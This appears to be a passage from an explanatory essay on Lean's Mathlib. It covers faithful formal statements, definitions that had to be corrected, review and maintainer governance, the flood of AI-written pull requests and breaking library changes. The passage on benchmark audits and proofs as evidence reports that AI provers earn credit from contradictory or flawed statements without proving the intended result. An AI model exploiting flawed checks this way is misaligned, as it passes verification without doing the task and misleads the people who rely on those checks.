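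Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, did ask authors. Their team, which included Buzzard, spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand, without proofs, for the main theorems of 50 papers from the Annals, a top mathematics journal. People with Lean experience reviewed each statement for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings of the paper. The team then ran three AI audits on every file.

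The audits found nothing of mathematical significance in 32 of the 50 cases. In seven, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. In the other 11, the team's own formalization was wrong, even though it had passed human review. The team fixed all 11 before release, and nobody has found another error since.

The seven faulty papers show why fidelity can't mean literal translation. One of them bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails. The paper's authors plainly meant ℓ to be at least 2, so the Lean version has to add that condition. Browning and colleagues corrected such statements to match what they presumed the authors meant, and consulted the authors when this was unclear.

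Larger collections have similar problems. Browning and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a repository of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 fixes for wrong formalizations by October 2026. That is about one fix for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed more than one. Many of the statements are open problems, so there is no known proof to test the formalization against. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) audited five collections used to test AI provers and found that some statements had contradictory hypotheses. No object satisfies such hypotheses, so any conclusion follows from them and a prover gets credit without proving the intended result.

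Unfaithful statements can also cause trouble inside a long proof. The quantum complexity project that produced *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* recorded one such case from its reviews. The source paper proved that one measure of error was exactly twice another, but the Lean draft stated only that the second was no larger than the first. The draft statement was true and correctly proved, but every later step that used it would have doubled the error. The reviewers restored the equality.

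### What a shared library adds

If a theorem's statement uses only definitions from a trusted library, the reader has far less to check. In July 2026 one AI model found a counterexample to a question in algebra, and another formalized it in 1,076 lines of Lean. In a passage reposted on skybrian-links, Buzzard reports that he needed less than five minutes to check the result because its statement used only concepts he trusts from Mathlib, such as Hopf algebras. The classification of finite simple groups is a far bigger theorem, but much of the extra time needed to read its statement comes from the 5,600 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not supply.

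Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales. Reviewers examine each one before it goes in, and every later theorem that uses it benefits from the same review. MIT's *Lecture 14* (2026) compares reusing a library result to buying a part off the shelf. Anyone who reuses a result still has to make sure its statement is the right one.

People also test definitions by using them. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* describes how people choose definitions for Mathlib, often after long trial and error. They formalize standard theorems with each candidate definition and drop the unwieldy ones. This mainly tests convenience, but it can also catch mistakes, since standard theorems tend to fail for a badly wrong definition.

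A well-tested definition can still be the wrong one for a particular theorem, as in Tao's case, where division of natural numbers worked as designed. Browning and colleagues found that papers often don't specify which of several standard notions they use. A "solution" of a differential equation may be a smooth function or one of several weaker kinds of object, and experts are expected to know which. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* lists "wrong mathlib concept" among its types of error.

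A standard library may also encourage everyone to adopt the same conventions. For instance, mathematicians define the Fourier transform with different constants, and people on Lean Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, have discussed whether Mathlib should settle such differences. One participant saw the appeal of a single convention but worried that mathematicians could then be forced to adopt some oddity of Lean.

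### Definitions that Mathlib had to correct

Mathlib's definition of an ordered commutative monoid was wrong for years. An ordered commutative monoid is a set with an addition and an ordering, in which adding the same element to both sides preserves the order, so if a ≤ b, then c + a ≤ c + b. Mathlib also required that if a + b < a + c, then b < c. The usual definition doesn't require this, and some ordinary examples fail it. Carneiro's example uses pairs of 0s and 1s, added entry by entry with 1 + 1 = 1. Adding (1,0) to itself gives (1,0), while adding (1,0) to (0,1) gives (1,1), which is larger. But (1,0) is not smaller than (0,1), because its first entry is bigger.

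In April 2019, *ordered commutative monoid* (Massot, 2019) pointed out that the comment describing the definition of an ordered commutative monoid was false. The comment was still there in May 2020, when Johan Commelin asked about it in *ordered_comm_monoid* (Commelin, 2018), a thread begun two years earlier. Reid Barton asked, "Are we sure it's not the definition that's wrong?" Commelin corrected the comment, and the definition was left unchanged.

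Two months later, in a separate thread also named *ordered_comm_monoid*, Kudryashov (2020) wanted to treat measures as an ordered monoid. Measures assign sizes to sets, and because those sizes can be infinite, the definition's extra requirement fails. Kudryashov proposed adding a second, weaker notion alongside the existing one. In August 2021 Scott Morrison asked where the requirement had come from and could find no source for it. Morrison removed it in *feat(algebra/ordered_monoid): correct definition*. Morrison had expected a disaster, but only four lemmas broke, and Morrison restored them by adding the missing condition as a hypothesis.

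The correction came more than two years after the first complaint. The error was an extra requirement that made theorems about ordered monoids less general than their names suggested. No theorem in the library was false, and the examples people cared about at the time all met the requirement.

The second case comes from topology. A residual set is one that contains the intersection of countably many dense open sets, and mathematicians treat such sets as large. In December 2022, Weilacher pointed out in *Wrong definition of residual?* that neither Mathlib's formal definition nor the comment above it matched the standard one. All three agree in Baire spaces, which include the real line, and Mathlib had used the notion only in those spaces. Kudryashov, who had written the definition, replied that he hadn't cared about other spaces. Weilacher's correction was under review by May 2023, and Mathlib's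 *Gδ sets* now gives the standard definition.

Mathlib's definition of a Turing machine was misleading rather than wrong, because it allowed infinitely many states. Spelier (2020) noticed this in *Computability by Turing machines*, while looking for a way to define which problems a computer can solve. A machine with infinitely many states can compute functions that no ordinary computer can. Carneiro explained that the file was never meant to define "computable", which Mathlib defines separately, and that users could add the finiteness condition themselves. But anyone who assumed the textbook meaning could have proved a theorem about "Turing machines" that did not mean what it seemed to.

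Both wrong definitions survived because they gave the right answer everywhere people had used them. More theorems about the same examples would not have exposed either one, and the ordered monoid became a problem only when somebody tried a new kind of example. Mathlib's definitions therefore deserve the most trust in settings where people already use them, and anyone who uses one in a new area should read it first. Other errors may remain in cases nobody has tried.

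### When a proof is evidence for a definition

A definition can be wrong even if people have proved the expected theorems about it. A participant in a Lean Zulip (2024) discussion gave a toy example that defines "GoldbachConjecture" to mean 1 + 1 = 2 and then proves it. The same participant still recommended proving many facts about a definition as a good way to reduce the risk of error. For the finite simple groups, Buzzard goes further and considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

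A proof is evidence for a definition to the extent that a wrong definition would have blocked it. Suppose that one formal statement in five is wrong, close to the rate that Browning and colleagues found, and that a prover succeeds on 90% of the correct ones. If it succeeds on only 5% of the wrong ones, a proof cuts the chance of error from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.4%

If the wrong statements are so weak that the prover can prove all of them, the chance that a statement is wrong after it has been proved is about 22%, slightly higher than before the proof. The success rates are invented, but they show why a proof can be excellent evidence that a statement is right in one case and worthless in another.

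The classification theorem is mostly the first kind of case. If a typing mistake had turned the definition of one sporadic group into that of some other group, the intended group would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. The proof is much weaker evidence against an entry so broad that it lets in groups that don't belong, because that mistake would make the theorem easier to prove. Separate proofs that every group on the list is simple and has the right number of elements would help to rule it out.

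The definition of an ordered monoid had a different error, an extra requirement. This gave people one more fact to use, so theorems about ordered monoids became easier to prove, and proving more of them could not have revealed the error. People found it through an example that should have met the definition but didn't.

Detecting a definition that is too loose requires the reverse test, which checks an example that should fail. A Lean Zulip (2026) discussion in February covered an AI-written definition of a reductive group, an important kind of symmetry group in algebra. A second AI model reviewed the draft and found that it made every group reductive. Trying to prove that a particular group is not reductive would have exposed the same mistake.

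AI provers make the second kind of case more common, because they search for any proof that works, and a flaw in the statement often allows the shortest one. So a surprisingly quick proof of a hard theorem is a reason to reread the statement. Browning and colleagues used this in their audits by asking the AI models to look for easy proofs and disproofs, either of which would suggest a mistake.

An open conjecture may have no proof of its main statement to learn from. Buzzard mentions a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Until somebody proves or refutes it, people can gain confidence in those lines only by reading them and proving smaller facts about the objects they define.

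## Who reviews changes and who decides

The kernel has normally accepted the proofs in a contribution before anyone reviews it. Baanen and colleagues point out that this lets newcomers propose changes without fear of breaking other people's proofs, because those proofs are still valid if the whole library compiles. Since it began, Mathlib has still required a human review of every change. Reviewers mostly judge what the kernel can't check, such as whether a definition is the right one and whether other people will be able to build on it.

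### What reviewers look for

According to the Lean community's *Mathlib's values*, reviewers give definitions the most attention. They also ask for basic lemmas about each new definition, ideally enough to determine it completely. These lemmas make the definition easier to use and provide some evidence that it means what it should.

Reviewers ask contributors to drop assumptions that a theorem's proof doesn't need. If a contributor proves a theorem about compact spaces without using compactness, the theorem is correct, but everyone who cites it will first have to prove that their space is compact. Mathlib takes the same approach to definitions, so its calculus also works over the p-adic numbers (a number system used in number theory as an alternative to the real numbers), and its manifolds can have infinitely many dimensions. One reason is that a narrow definition is more likely to need changing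 later, which would break projects that depend on it.

Reviewers also check that names follow Mathlib's strict naming scheme and that each theorem is in a sensible file. Good placement makes a theorem easier to find and lets people who need only part of the library load less of it. Other checks cover speed, comments and whether a long proof is readable.

These standards are high partly because Mathlib's maintainers agree to maintain everything they accept indefinitely. If a new version of Lean breaks a proof, they are responsible for repairing it, even if the author left years ago. The Lean community's slogan about this is "zero sorrys is a starting point, not an end point", where a "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

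Review is also how most contributors learn to write good Lean. Newcomers often gain more from review than the library gains from their contributions. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, adds that review catches malicious code and spreads knowledge of the library to more people.

Review misses some errors. In the project on papers from the Annals of Mathematics, 11 of 50 formal statements were still wrong after people with Lean experience had reviewed them.

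### One pull request, step by step

A pull request is a proposed change to a library, submitted for review. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* explains how pull requests are handled, and Baanen and colleagues describe the software that helps with this process.

1. The contributor copies the repository, makes the change and opens a pull request. Small requests are easier to review, so contributors should split large ones. They also list any definitions or theorems they have moved or deleted.
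2. Automatic checks build the library with the change, look for missing proofs and added axioms, and run linters, which check for style problems and known pitfalls. A script labels the request by area, such as topology. Another posts a summary of renamed lemmas and changed imports.
3. If the checks pass, the request appears on a public review queue. It drops off the queue if it conflicts with a more recent change or depends on another unfinished request.
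4. Anyone can review it. If the author has to change something, a reviewer adds the label "awaiting-author", which takes the request off the queue. The author makes the changes and removes the label, and a new round begins.
5. When a member of the official reviewer team is satisfied, that person writes "maintainer merge" in a comment, which notifies the maintainers.
6. A maintainer makes the final decision. Maintainers can also review a request themselves without waiting for a recommendation. If only small corrections remain, the maintainer may "delegate" the request, which allows the author to finish it and start the merge.
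7. A program called bors builds the library with the change once more and adds the change only if everything still compiles.

The last build is necessary because two changes can each work separately but fail together, for example if one deletes a lemma that the other starts to use.

Baanen and colleagues compare the reviewers to a journal's referees and the maintainers to its editors. About a third of the requests merged in the year before their 2025 paper had a reviewer's approval first. Rothgang gives the same proportion for August 2026, so maintainers still handle most requests without a reviewer's approval.

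A reviewer's recommendation to merge a change doesn't guarantee a quick decision. Baanen and colleagues show part of a list of stale requests from 2025, including one to define free monads, a structure used in programming. That request had two approvals and a recommendation to merge, but it had spent 66 days in review with nobody assigned to it.

Authors may label a request "easy" if it adds a single lemma or corrects a typo, and maintainers often look at requests with this label first. The label is generally wrong for anything that changes more than 25 lines, adds a definition or alters an existing statement.

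### Who has the final say

Mathlib had 28 maintainers in August 2026, according to Rothgang, plus 32 reviewers who could recommend changes but not merge them. A year earlier, Baanen and colleagues put the number of maintainers at around 30 and described it as growing steadily, but it has hardly changed since. The number of contributors has reached 770, or about 27.5 per maintainer.

The maintainers choose reviewers based on their record. The Lean community's *Mathlib reviewers* describes them as experienced members whose contributions and reviews have been good. The maintainers are the library's technical leadership. They try to decide by consensus rather than majority vote, and they hold almost all technical discussions in public. Rothgang's overview of this system mentions no elections, fixed terms or tie-breaking rule. In practice, a change is not merged without a maintainer's approval.

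The maintainers' authority is independent of any employer. In 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy started the Mathlib Initiative, which pays people to support the library. In the thread *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* (Massot, 2025), Johan Commelin said that the Initiative would help with reviewing while the maintainers kept the power to decide. Chris Hughes, a member of the reviewer team, worried that many people would miss the distinction, since the Initiative would be the only legal entity with "Mathlib" in its name.

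Other libraries divide authority differently. The editors of the Archive of Formal Proofs decide whether to accept an entry, but they leave its design largely to the authors. New submissions have to pass automatic style checks, while older entries do not. Mizar has a library committee. According to Baanen and colleagues, review became mandatory there in 2006, seventeen years after the library began.

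Rocq's core team is in charge of the proof assistant. Its developers moved to GitHub and pull requests, as Mathlib did, and have had trouble dividing reviews among themselves. But each of the many packages written in Rocq has its own maintainers. Nobody could make Coquelicot and Mathematical Components, for example, organise algebra in the same way.

An archive can avoid many design disputes by accepting both versions. If two authors prefer different definitions of a graph, each can publish an entry. In an integrated library like Mathlib, the maintainers have to choose one definition, and anyone who preferred the other has to use it or work elsewhere. Agreement is therefore more valuable there than in an archive, but also slower to reach.

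The departure of a maintainer is also a bigger problem in an integrated library. The maintainers promise as a group to look after accepted code, so the promise still holds when one of them leaves, but that person's knowledge of the subject may be harder to replace. Baanen and colleagues think it is useful to have several knowledgeable maintainers in each area, so that they can discuss difficult decisions. The Lean community warns contributors that Mathlib's maintainers may turn down material outside their interests because they would find it hard to maintain. If the only specialist in an area leaves, the code already accepted in that area becomes hard to maintain for the same reason.

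### How a queue grows

Reviewers were falling behind well before AI systems wrote much Lean. In *PSA* (July 2022), Commelin announced a "queue crisis" on behalf of the maintainers and asked for a few days to work out a lasting solution. In *Starting a triage team* (April 2025), Rothgang looked for volunteers to take turns spending about an hour a week on stale requests. Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open requests later that year. The Lean community's guide for contributors put the number at just under 2,000 in September 2025 and suggested that people in a hurry start a separate project.

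Only about 300 of those requests were in the review backlog, according to the Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* for October 2025 to September 2026. The rest, a majority, were presumably waiting for their authors, for another request or for someone to resolve a conflict. The median wait for a review was around two weeks.

Little's law connects the length of a queue to the time people wait in it. If the queue is neither growing nor shrinking over the long run,

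number waiting = arrival rate × average waiting time

The law uses the average wait, which is usually longer than the median because a few requests wait for months. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution, a standard assumption in queueing theory, a median of two weeks means an average of about 2.9 weeks. Dividing 300 by 2.9 gives an arrival rate of roughly 100 review rounds a week, and the same pull request may go through several rounds.

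The Initiative aimed for a response within a week in 90% of rounds by September 2026. Under the same assumption, the average wait would have to be about three days. With 100 arrivals a week, the queue would hold about 43 requests instead of 300. To meet the target, the Initiative planned to hire an editorial team of research mathematicians, who would do first reviews and pass requests to the right experts. It also planned better software, including a tool to close stale requests automatically.

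The Initiative's roadmap promised quarterly reports on review times, but the Initiative does not appear to have published a figure showing whether it met the target. In the January 2026 abstract for *The Mathlib Initiative*, a talk about the new editorial support and tools, Commelin (2026) still listed review times among the challenges of Mathlib's growth.

The one-week target applies to each round of review, not to the whole process. The Initiative measures the time from when an author submits a request or finishes a set of corrections until the next review response. A contribution that needs five rounds could therefore spend up to five weeks with reviewers, plus however long the author takes, without missing the target.

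Little's law stops being useful when requests arrive faster than people can review them, because the queue keeps growing. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 rounds a week and 110 arrive. The queue grows by 10 a week, from 300 to 820 after a year. If reviewers take requests in order, someone who joins then will wait more than eight weeks. If 200 arrive each week instead, the queue reaches 5,500 in a year and the wait exceeds a year.

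Even requests that reviewers reject quickly take time. If a quick rejection takes a tenth as long as a proper review, 100 bad requests a week take as much time as ten reviews. If reviewers were only just keeping up, this extra work is enough to make the queue grow as it does in the first example.

Overload can also drive reviewers away, which worsens the shortage. A Linux kernel reviewer gave up memory-management duties because of the time lost to low-quality AI-written patches, according to *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* (Tom's Hardware).

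### AI-written submissions

Mathlib allows contributors to use AI, with conditions. The Lean community's guide for contributors and Rothgang's account of the rules in August 2026 include three main ones:

- Contributors must disclose in the pull request which tools they used and how.
- They must understand everything an AI system wrote for them and be able to vouch for all the code.
- They must not use AI to write comments on GitHub or on Lean Zulip.

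The Lean community also uses an "LLM-generated" label to mark requests written by a language model. In March 2026 it judged that AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin". People who want to help without learning to write Lean themselves would take more of the maintainers' effort than their contribution was worth. Rothgang still considered AI code not good enough in August, and further policy changes were under discussion.

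The objection to AI-written proofs is mainly about code quality, since the kernel can check whether they are correct. In a Lean Zulip discussion in February 2026, Joseph Myers suggested that AI proofs could be ten times too long at each of several levels, with overlong individual arguments, too many intermediate lemmas, and larger pieces repeated in slightly different versions. These factors multiply, so two such levels would make a proof 100 times too long. The estimate was informal, but length matters to a library that has to repair its code after every Lean release.

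Commelin made a different argument in another Lean Zulip discussion that month. AI systems produce code that looks useful and polished whether or not it is, so a reviewer can learn little from its appearance. Commelin wanted people to test such code thoroughly in projects downstream of Mathlib before proposing it for Mathlib itself.

Maintainers of ordinary software face the same pressure. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying databases. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that the number of open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 requests in under three hours.

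DataFusion's maintainers responded by limiting people without write access to three open requests at a time. They also began to turn away fully autonomous agents and to close requests whose authors didn't answer questions. Some automatic test jobs were waiting more than seven hours to start, so the maintainers moved the tests for outside contributions to the contributors' own accounts. That fixed the delay, but the number of open requests was still rising in December.

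Lamb also asks for changes much more often than before. One request began with more than 1,200 lines of changes that were hard to verify. After several revisions, the merged version had 191 lines and showed clearly what had changed. The revisions improved the result but took a good deal of a reviewer's attention.

### How common flagged submissions are

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) has the best figures on how maintainers treat such submissions. "Slop" is a common term for low-quality AI output. The researchers searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in a title or label. They found 1,959 and kept 1,786 after removing 173 false matches by hand. They then read the discussions and recorded who closed each request and why.

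The monthly number of flagged pull requests stayed at five or fewer until late summer 2025 and peaked at 342 in May 2026. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 flagged requests, whereas an older study of pull requests from before AI coding tools found a merge rate of about 85%. Flagged requests had a median of one commit and two changed files, so they were typically no larger than those in the older study. Half of the rejected requests were closed within about six hours.

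Only 14% of the authors disclosed upfront that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Maintainers often objected that the author had broken the project's AI policy (141 cases), that the changes made no sense (122) or that the request looked AI-generated (117). In 439 cases they gave no reason. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue was the cause, but acknowledge that some projects may have a policy of not replying.

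Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged requests, and two of them, Hugging Face's Transformers and a Python tool called Click, accounted for 42% of those requests. The same two accounted for 339 of the 439 cases without a reason. Raskin and colleagues conclude that the problem may be less severe across open source than it seems to the maintainers who face it.

Their count is a lower bound, however, because it depends on the words maintainers use. The search terms do not include Mathlib's label, "LLM-generated", so the study would have missed a Mathlib request that carried only that label. Some of the increase may also reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop". The researchers relied on the judgment of maintainers, who may sometimes have mistaken a beginner's work for AI-generated work.

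The six-hour figure probably understates the burden on a formal library too. Maintainers can quickly flag an obviously bad request. Requests that look plausible take longer to judge, and people may never label them as slop. In the study, 42 requests failed to build and 64 contained incorrect fixes. An AI-written Lean proof that compiles has neither problem, so a reviewer has to decide whether the design is good and whether anyone needs the result, which are the slowest questions to answer.

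### Strict gates and newcomers

The case for strict review is stronger in a formal library than in most software, because maintainers promise to look after what they accept and so much other work depends on it. Removing a bad definition after people have built on it can take far more work than rejecting it at the start. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven prominent members of the Lean community support a large formalization effort and are generally optimistic about AI, but they think a badly run effort would more likely cause lasting damage than merely waste resources.

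Buzzard, one of the seven, had also argued the opposing case on Lean Zulip in February, when another user asked what use there was for a badly written proof that nobody could read or maintain. Buzzard replied that such proofs were part of the route to AI proofs of new theorems that people can't prove, including some that Mathlib can't yet even state "because it moves too slowly". High standards do slow Mathlib down, but faster work can happen outside it, for example in Tau Ceti, whose contributors are AI systems.

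The harm to newcomers is harder to avoid. Opening a pull request used to take real effort, which maintainers could treat as a sign of commitment. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) recalls prioritising new contributors because helping them learn was an investment in the community. He now plans to concentrate on people who use the software. Raskin and colleagues summarise a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, which found that merge rates had fallen, and more so for one-time contributors than for others. The comparison doesn't show how much of the extra fall came from worse submissions and how much from warier maintainers.

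Lamb thinks less is lost than before, because people can now learn programming better and faster from AI tools than from an overworked maintainer. This is less convincing for Mathlib, whose reviewers mainly teach newcomers how to design definitions and theorems that fit the rest of the library. The Lean community considers this the weakest aspect of AI code.

Some restrictions on submissions affect beginners much more than others do. Some projects reject people because their accounts are new, which affects every genuine newcomer. A limit of three open requests barely affects a beginner working on one. It mainly helps against accounts that submit dozens, and it wouldn't stop most of the requests that maintainers flagged in the study, since the median author had only one.

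Asking authors to explain their changes in their own words is probably a better test. People who have done the work can pass it without a reputation, but it usually stops those who have only forwarded a machine's output. The Rust Project's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) gives a similar reason for its rules. Reviewers want to hear what the author thinks, and they can ask a language model themselves if they want its opinion. Mathlib's ban on AI-written comments serves the same purpose. However, the test takes reviewers' time, and people who are not fluent in English may find it harder to pass without AI help.

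AI could also do some of the reviewing. In *botbaki* (Morrison 2026), Myers proposed using it for the more mechanical parts of a Mathlib review, and Morrison replied with a link to a tool that already did this. Such a tool could give a newcomer a first response within minutes. But Lamb reports that maintainers in his own field increasingly approve requests seemingly because a coding agent has approved them, and that the code gets worse. In Mathlib, this risk would be greatest for definitions.

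Mathlib also needs newcomers because its future reviewers will come from among them. Rothgang argues that the library can grow only if its group of reviewers grows too, and has announced a training camp for reviewers near Bonn in mid-January 2027.

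## What happens when the library changes under its users

When a maintainer merges a pull request, the change affects everyone who builds on that part of the library. Some changes are breaking, which means that existing code stops compiling, or still compiles but means something different. Breaking changes are common in Mathlib because generalising a definition or reorganising an untidy area often alters something that other files use.

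### What can break

Baanen and colleagues write that the vast majority of adjustments are very simple and involve only a renamed theorem or definition, a renamed file or a superficial change of syntax. The harder cases are best documented for Isabelle, because Luan, Sanan and colleagues (2025) ran old proofs from the Archive of Formal Proofs under newer versions of Isabelle for *Why the Proof Fails in Different Versions of Theorem Provers*. The first example below is from the August 2026 release notes in the Lean Language Reference, and the rest are from their work.

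| What changed | Example | What a user sees |
|---|---|---|
| A name | "Int.Linear" became "Int.Internal.Linear" in Lean | An unknown name |
| A file | "Euclidean_Division" became "Euclidean_Rings" in Isabelle's standard library | A failed import |
| A definition | The degree of a regular graph changed from an integer to a natural number | A type error, or nothing |
| Automation | Isabelle's developers added simplification rules about maximums | A proof that fails for no visible reason |
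| The prover | Isabelle dropped an old proof command called "guess" | A syntax error |

In the automation example, a proof broke even though nobody had renamed or removed anything. Isabelle users often finish a proof with the command "auto", which tries thousands of simplification rules, theorems that Isabelle may apply automatically. In Isabelle2021-1 the developers added some true and harmless-looking rules about the maximum of two numbers. A proof about limits in the archive ended with "auto", and its goal contained a maximum. With the new rules, "auto" simplified the goal in an unhelpful direction, could not backtrack, and failed. Replacing "auto" with "blast", a different automatic method, fixed the proof, but finding the one responsible rule among thousands can take far longer than the repair.

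### How often each kind occurs

Luan and colleagues took four Isabelle releases from 2021 to 2023 and checked each older version of the archive against every newer release. A normal build stops at the first error in a file, which hides any later ones, so their program replaced each failing step with Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof and continued. It limited each command to ten minutes because a change in the simplification rules can cause an endless loop. After they removed duplicates and errors unrelated to the upgrade, 12,079 failures remained.

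| Category | What goes wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic proof errors | A proof step uses a name or syntax that no longer exists | 7,170 | 59.4% |
| Semantic proof errors | A well-formed step no longer proves its goal | 3,183 | 26.4% |
| Term errors | Isabelle cannot read a formula, or its types do not fit | 864 | 7.2% |
| Isabelle/ML errors | Code that extends Isabelle itself no longer works | 322 | 2.7% |
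| Theory errors | An import or the structure of a file is wrong | 243 | 2.0% |
| Others | The error message doesn't reveal the stage | 297 | 2.5% |

Half of all the failures produced the same error message, for an undefined fact. To find the causes, Luan and colleagues diagnosed 6,562 failures automatically and examined 418 of the rest by hand. They combined the two groups into a representative sample of 890. Renaming and moving caused 38% of the failures in that sample. Another 31% came from re-formalization, or expressing the same concept in a different form, for example by swapping the order of a function's arguments. Changes to automation caused 7%, and changes of meaning caused less than 3%.

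The three upgrades between consecutive releases caused one new failure for every 1,100 to 2,100 lines of proof. At that rate, a project of 100,000 lines would need roughly 50 to 90 repairs per upgrade. Isabelle usually has one release a year, while Lean has about one a month. The mix of failures may also differ in other systems, whose libraries are organised differently.

### Changes that cause no error

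Real changes of meaning make up a small share partly because the study counted only failures. If a lemma still compiles but no longer means what its author intended, a program can't detect the problem without information about that intention, so Luan and colleagues left such cases out.

The function "twice", defined earlier as n + n, shows how this can happen. Suppose a maintainer redefines it as n + n + n. The theorem twice_add is still true, so the maintainer repairs its proof and merges the change. A downstream project has a theorem about "twice" whose proof uses only twice_add. That theorem still compiles without a warning, but it is now about tripling. If the project had included a one-line test that twice 3 = 6, the test would have failed and alerted the project's owner.

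Mathlib's ordered monoids have undergone both kinds of change. When Morrison removed the mistaken extra requirement in 2021, only four lemmas broke. Every other theorem about ordered monoids still compiled and now covered more structures. Later, contributors split the notion into separate parts to make Lean's searches faster. As Baanen and colleagues explain, a user who used to assume an "OrderedCommMonoid" now has to assume a monoid, an ordering and a compatibility condition between them. The mathematics is the same, but code that used the old class needs rewriting. The number of errors after an upgrade is therefore a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed.

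The axioms a theorem depends on can also change without warning. Lean finds them by tracing every lemma behind the proof. If a maintainer gives a basic lemma a new proof that uses the axiom of choice, every theorem that relies on the lemma will depend on that axiom. The theorems mean what they did before, and most mathematicians won't care. But a project that promises to avoid the axiom of choice has to check its theorems again after each upgrade.

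A new Lean release can also change how existing programs run. The August 2026 release corrected how Lean rounds decimal numbers when converting them to floating point, so an unchanged program could produce slightly different results. It also changed what one low-level function returns to programs written in C. According to the release notes, a C program that uses this function will probably crash unless it is updated.

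### Keeping an old name working

Deprecation means keeping an old name working for a time while warning users to move to its replacement. If Mathlib's maintainers wanted to rename a theorem from twice_sum to twice_add, they could write:

```lean
theorem twice_add (a b : ℕ) : twice (a + b) = twice a + twice b := add_add_add_comm a b a b
@[deprecated (since := "2026-12-01")] alias twice_sum := twice_add
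```

The first line gives the theorem its new name. The second keeps the old name, twice_sum, as an alias, so projects that use it still compile, but their owners see a warning with the new name. Mathlib keeps such aliases for several months.

Renamed files need a different method because Lean loads all imports before it looks for deprecated names, so a missing file would stop the build before any warning appeared. Mathlib's contributors therefore leave a file under the old name to import the right material, and a linter warning shows users what to import instead.

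A deprecated alias helps only people who upgrade while it exists. If the maintainers delete it after six months, someone who upgrades monthly gets a warning and plenty of time, but someone who upgrades once a year may see a working proof fail with an unknown-name error and no earlier warning. Deprecation also can't help when a definition changes under the same name, because the name can have only one meaning at a time.

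Isabelle's developers record changes in a log and mark the breaking ones "INCOMPATIBILITY". Luan and colleagues found 50 documented fixes for changes to the Isabelle library in the logs for the releases they studied, and 39 were simple adjustments such as renaming a theorem. The logs are incomplete, and one change to a function in Isabelle's own code was missing, so anyone affected had to read the source code to find out what had happened.

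### How Mathlib keeps up with Lean

The Lean community's *The first official release of Lean 4* set out a plan for roughly monthly releases and said the developers could not yet promise backwards compatibility and would only document breaking changes. The monthly pace has held. The release list in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.37.0-rc1* (2026) dates version 4.25.0 to 14 November 2025 and version 4.36.0 to 16 November 2026, with ten other main versions and seven smaller updates in between.

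Lean's developers also publish a test version every night, and Mathlib has a separate branch that follows these nightly versions. Mathlib's maintainers can therefore find most problems and report them to the developers before the official release, and much of the repair work is already done when the release comes out. If the only available repair is unsatisfactory, the maintainers mark it with an "adaptation note" so that somebody can return to it. Occasionally there is no simple repair, and they switch the old behaviour back on with a compatibility flag.

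Version 4.33.0 of Lean, from August 2026, introduced a change of this kind. Lean often has to decide whether two expressions are the same. It can see that "twice 3" equals "3 + 3" only if it unfolds the definition of "twice". The release made Lean unfold fewer definitions when it compares certain types, which gives users more control and works better in large projects. But some lemmas no longer applied, because Lean could no longer see that the types matched. This line restores the old behaviour:

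```lean
set_option backward.isDefEq.respectTransparency.types false
```

The release notes advise using the flag on as little code as possible. The lasting fix is to correct the lemma or goal whose types don't match, or to mark the definitions that Lean may unfold.

### Who does the repairs

Anyone who makes a breaking change to Mathlib has to repair everything in the library that it affects before the change can be merged. They don't have to repair downstream projects, whose maintainers have to update their own code. Baanen and colleagues warn that a project that falls too far behind may become unable to contribute its results to Mathlib.

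Lean's developers have automated part of the work. The Lean Language Reference describes a template for new mathematics projects that tries to upgrade them automatically when new versions of Lean and Mathlib appear. In 2025 Lean still had no equivalent of Isabelle's tools for testing how a change affects dependent projects. The Lean FRO includes such testing in its plans up to February 2027.

According to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), Isabelle's developers have taken on the burden of keeping every entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs working with the current development version. Authors may add to their entries as long as other entries that depend on them still work. Wenzel (2019), in *Isabelle technology for the Archive of Formal Proofs with application to MMT*, calls this model conservative because the developers always carry a change through to the applications in the archive. They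 need fast feedback to do this. In 2019, a full build of Isabelle and the archive took an hour and 14 minutes on a machine running many tasks in parallel, and used 42 hours of processor time.

Rocq's policy is in between. Its developers test proposed changes on a selection of outside projects and normally update any that break. They also help maintain the Platform, a bundle of libraries and tools that work together. *Reliably Reproducing Machine-Checked Proofs with the Coq Platform* (2022) points out that some projects in the Platform were not in the test suite, and many in the test suite were not in the Platform. Each release of the Platform supported several versions of the prover, so users could upgrade the prover and their libraries at different times. Researchers could put other code in a package archive whose maintainers did little reviewing or updating.

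| Library | Who repairs the code that a change breaks | Who has to manage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | The contributor, within Mathlib only | Every downstream project |
| Archive of Formal Proofs | Mostly Isabelle's developers, for all entries | Projects outside the archive |
| Rocq | Rocq's developers, for projects in the test suite | Authors of all other packages |

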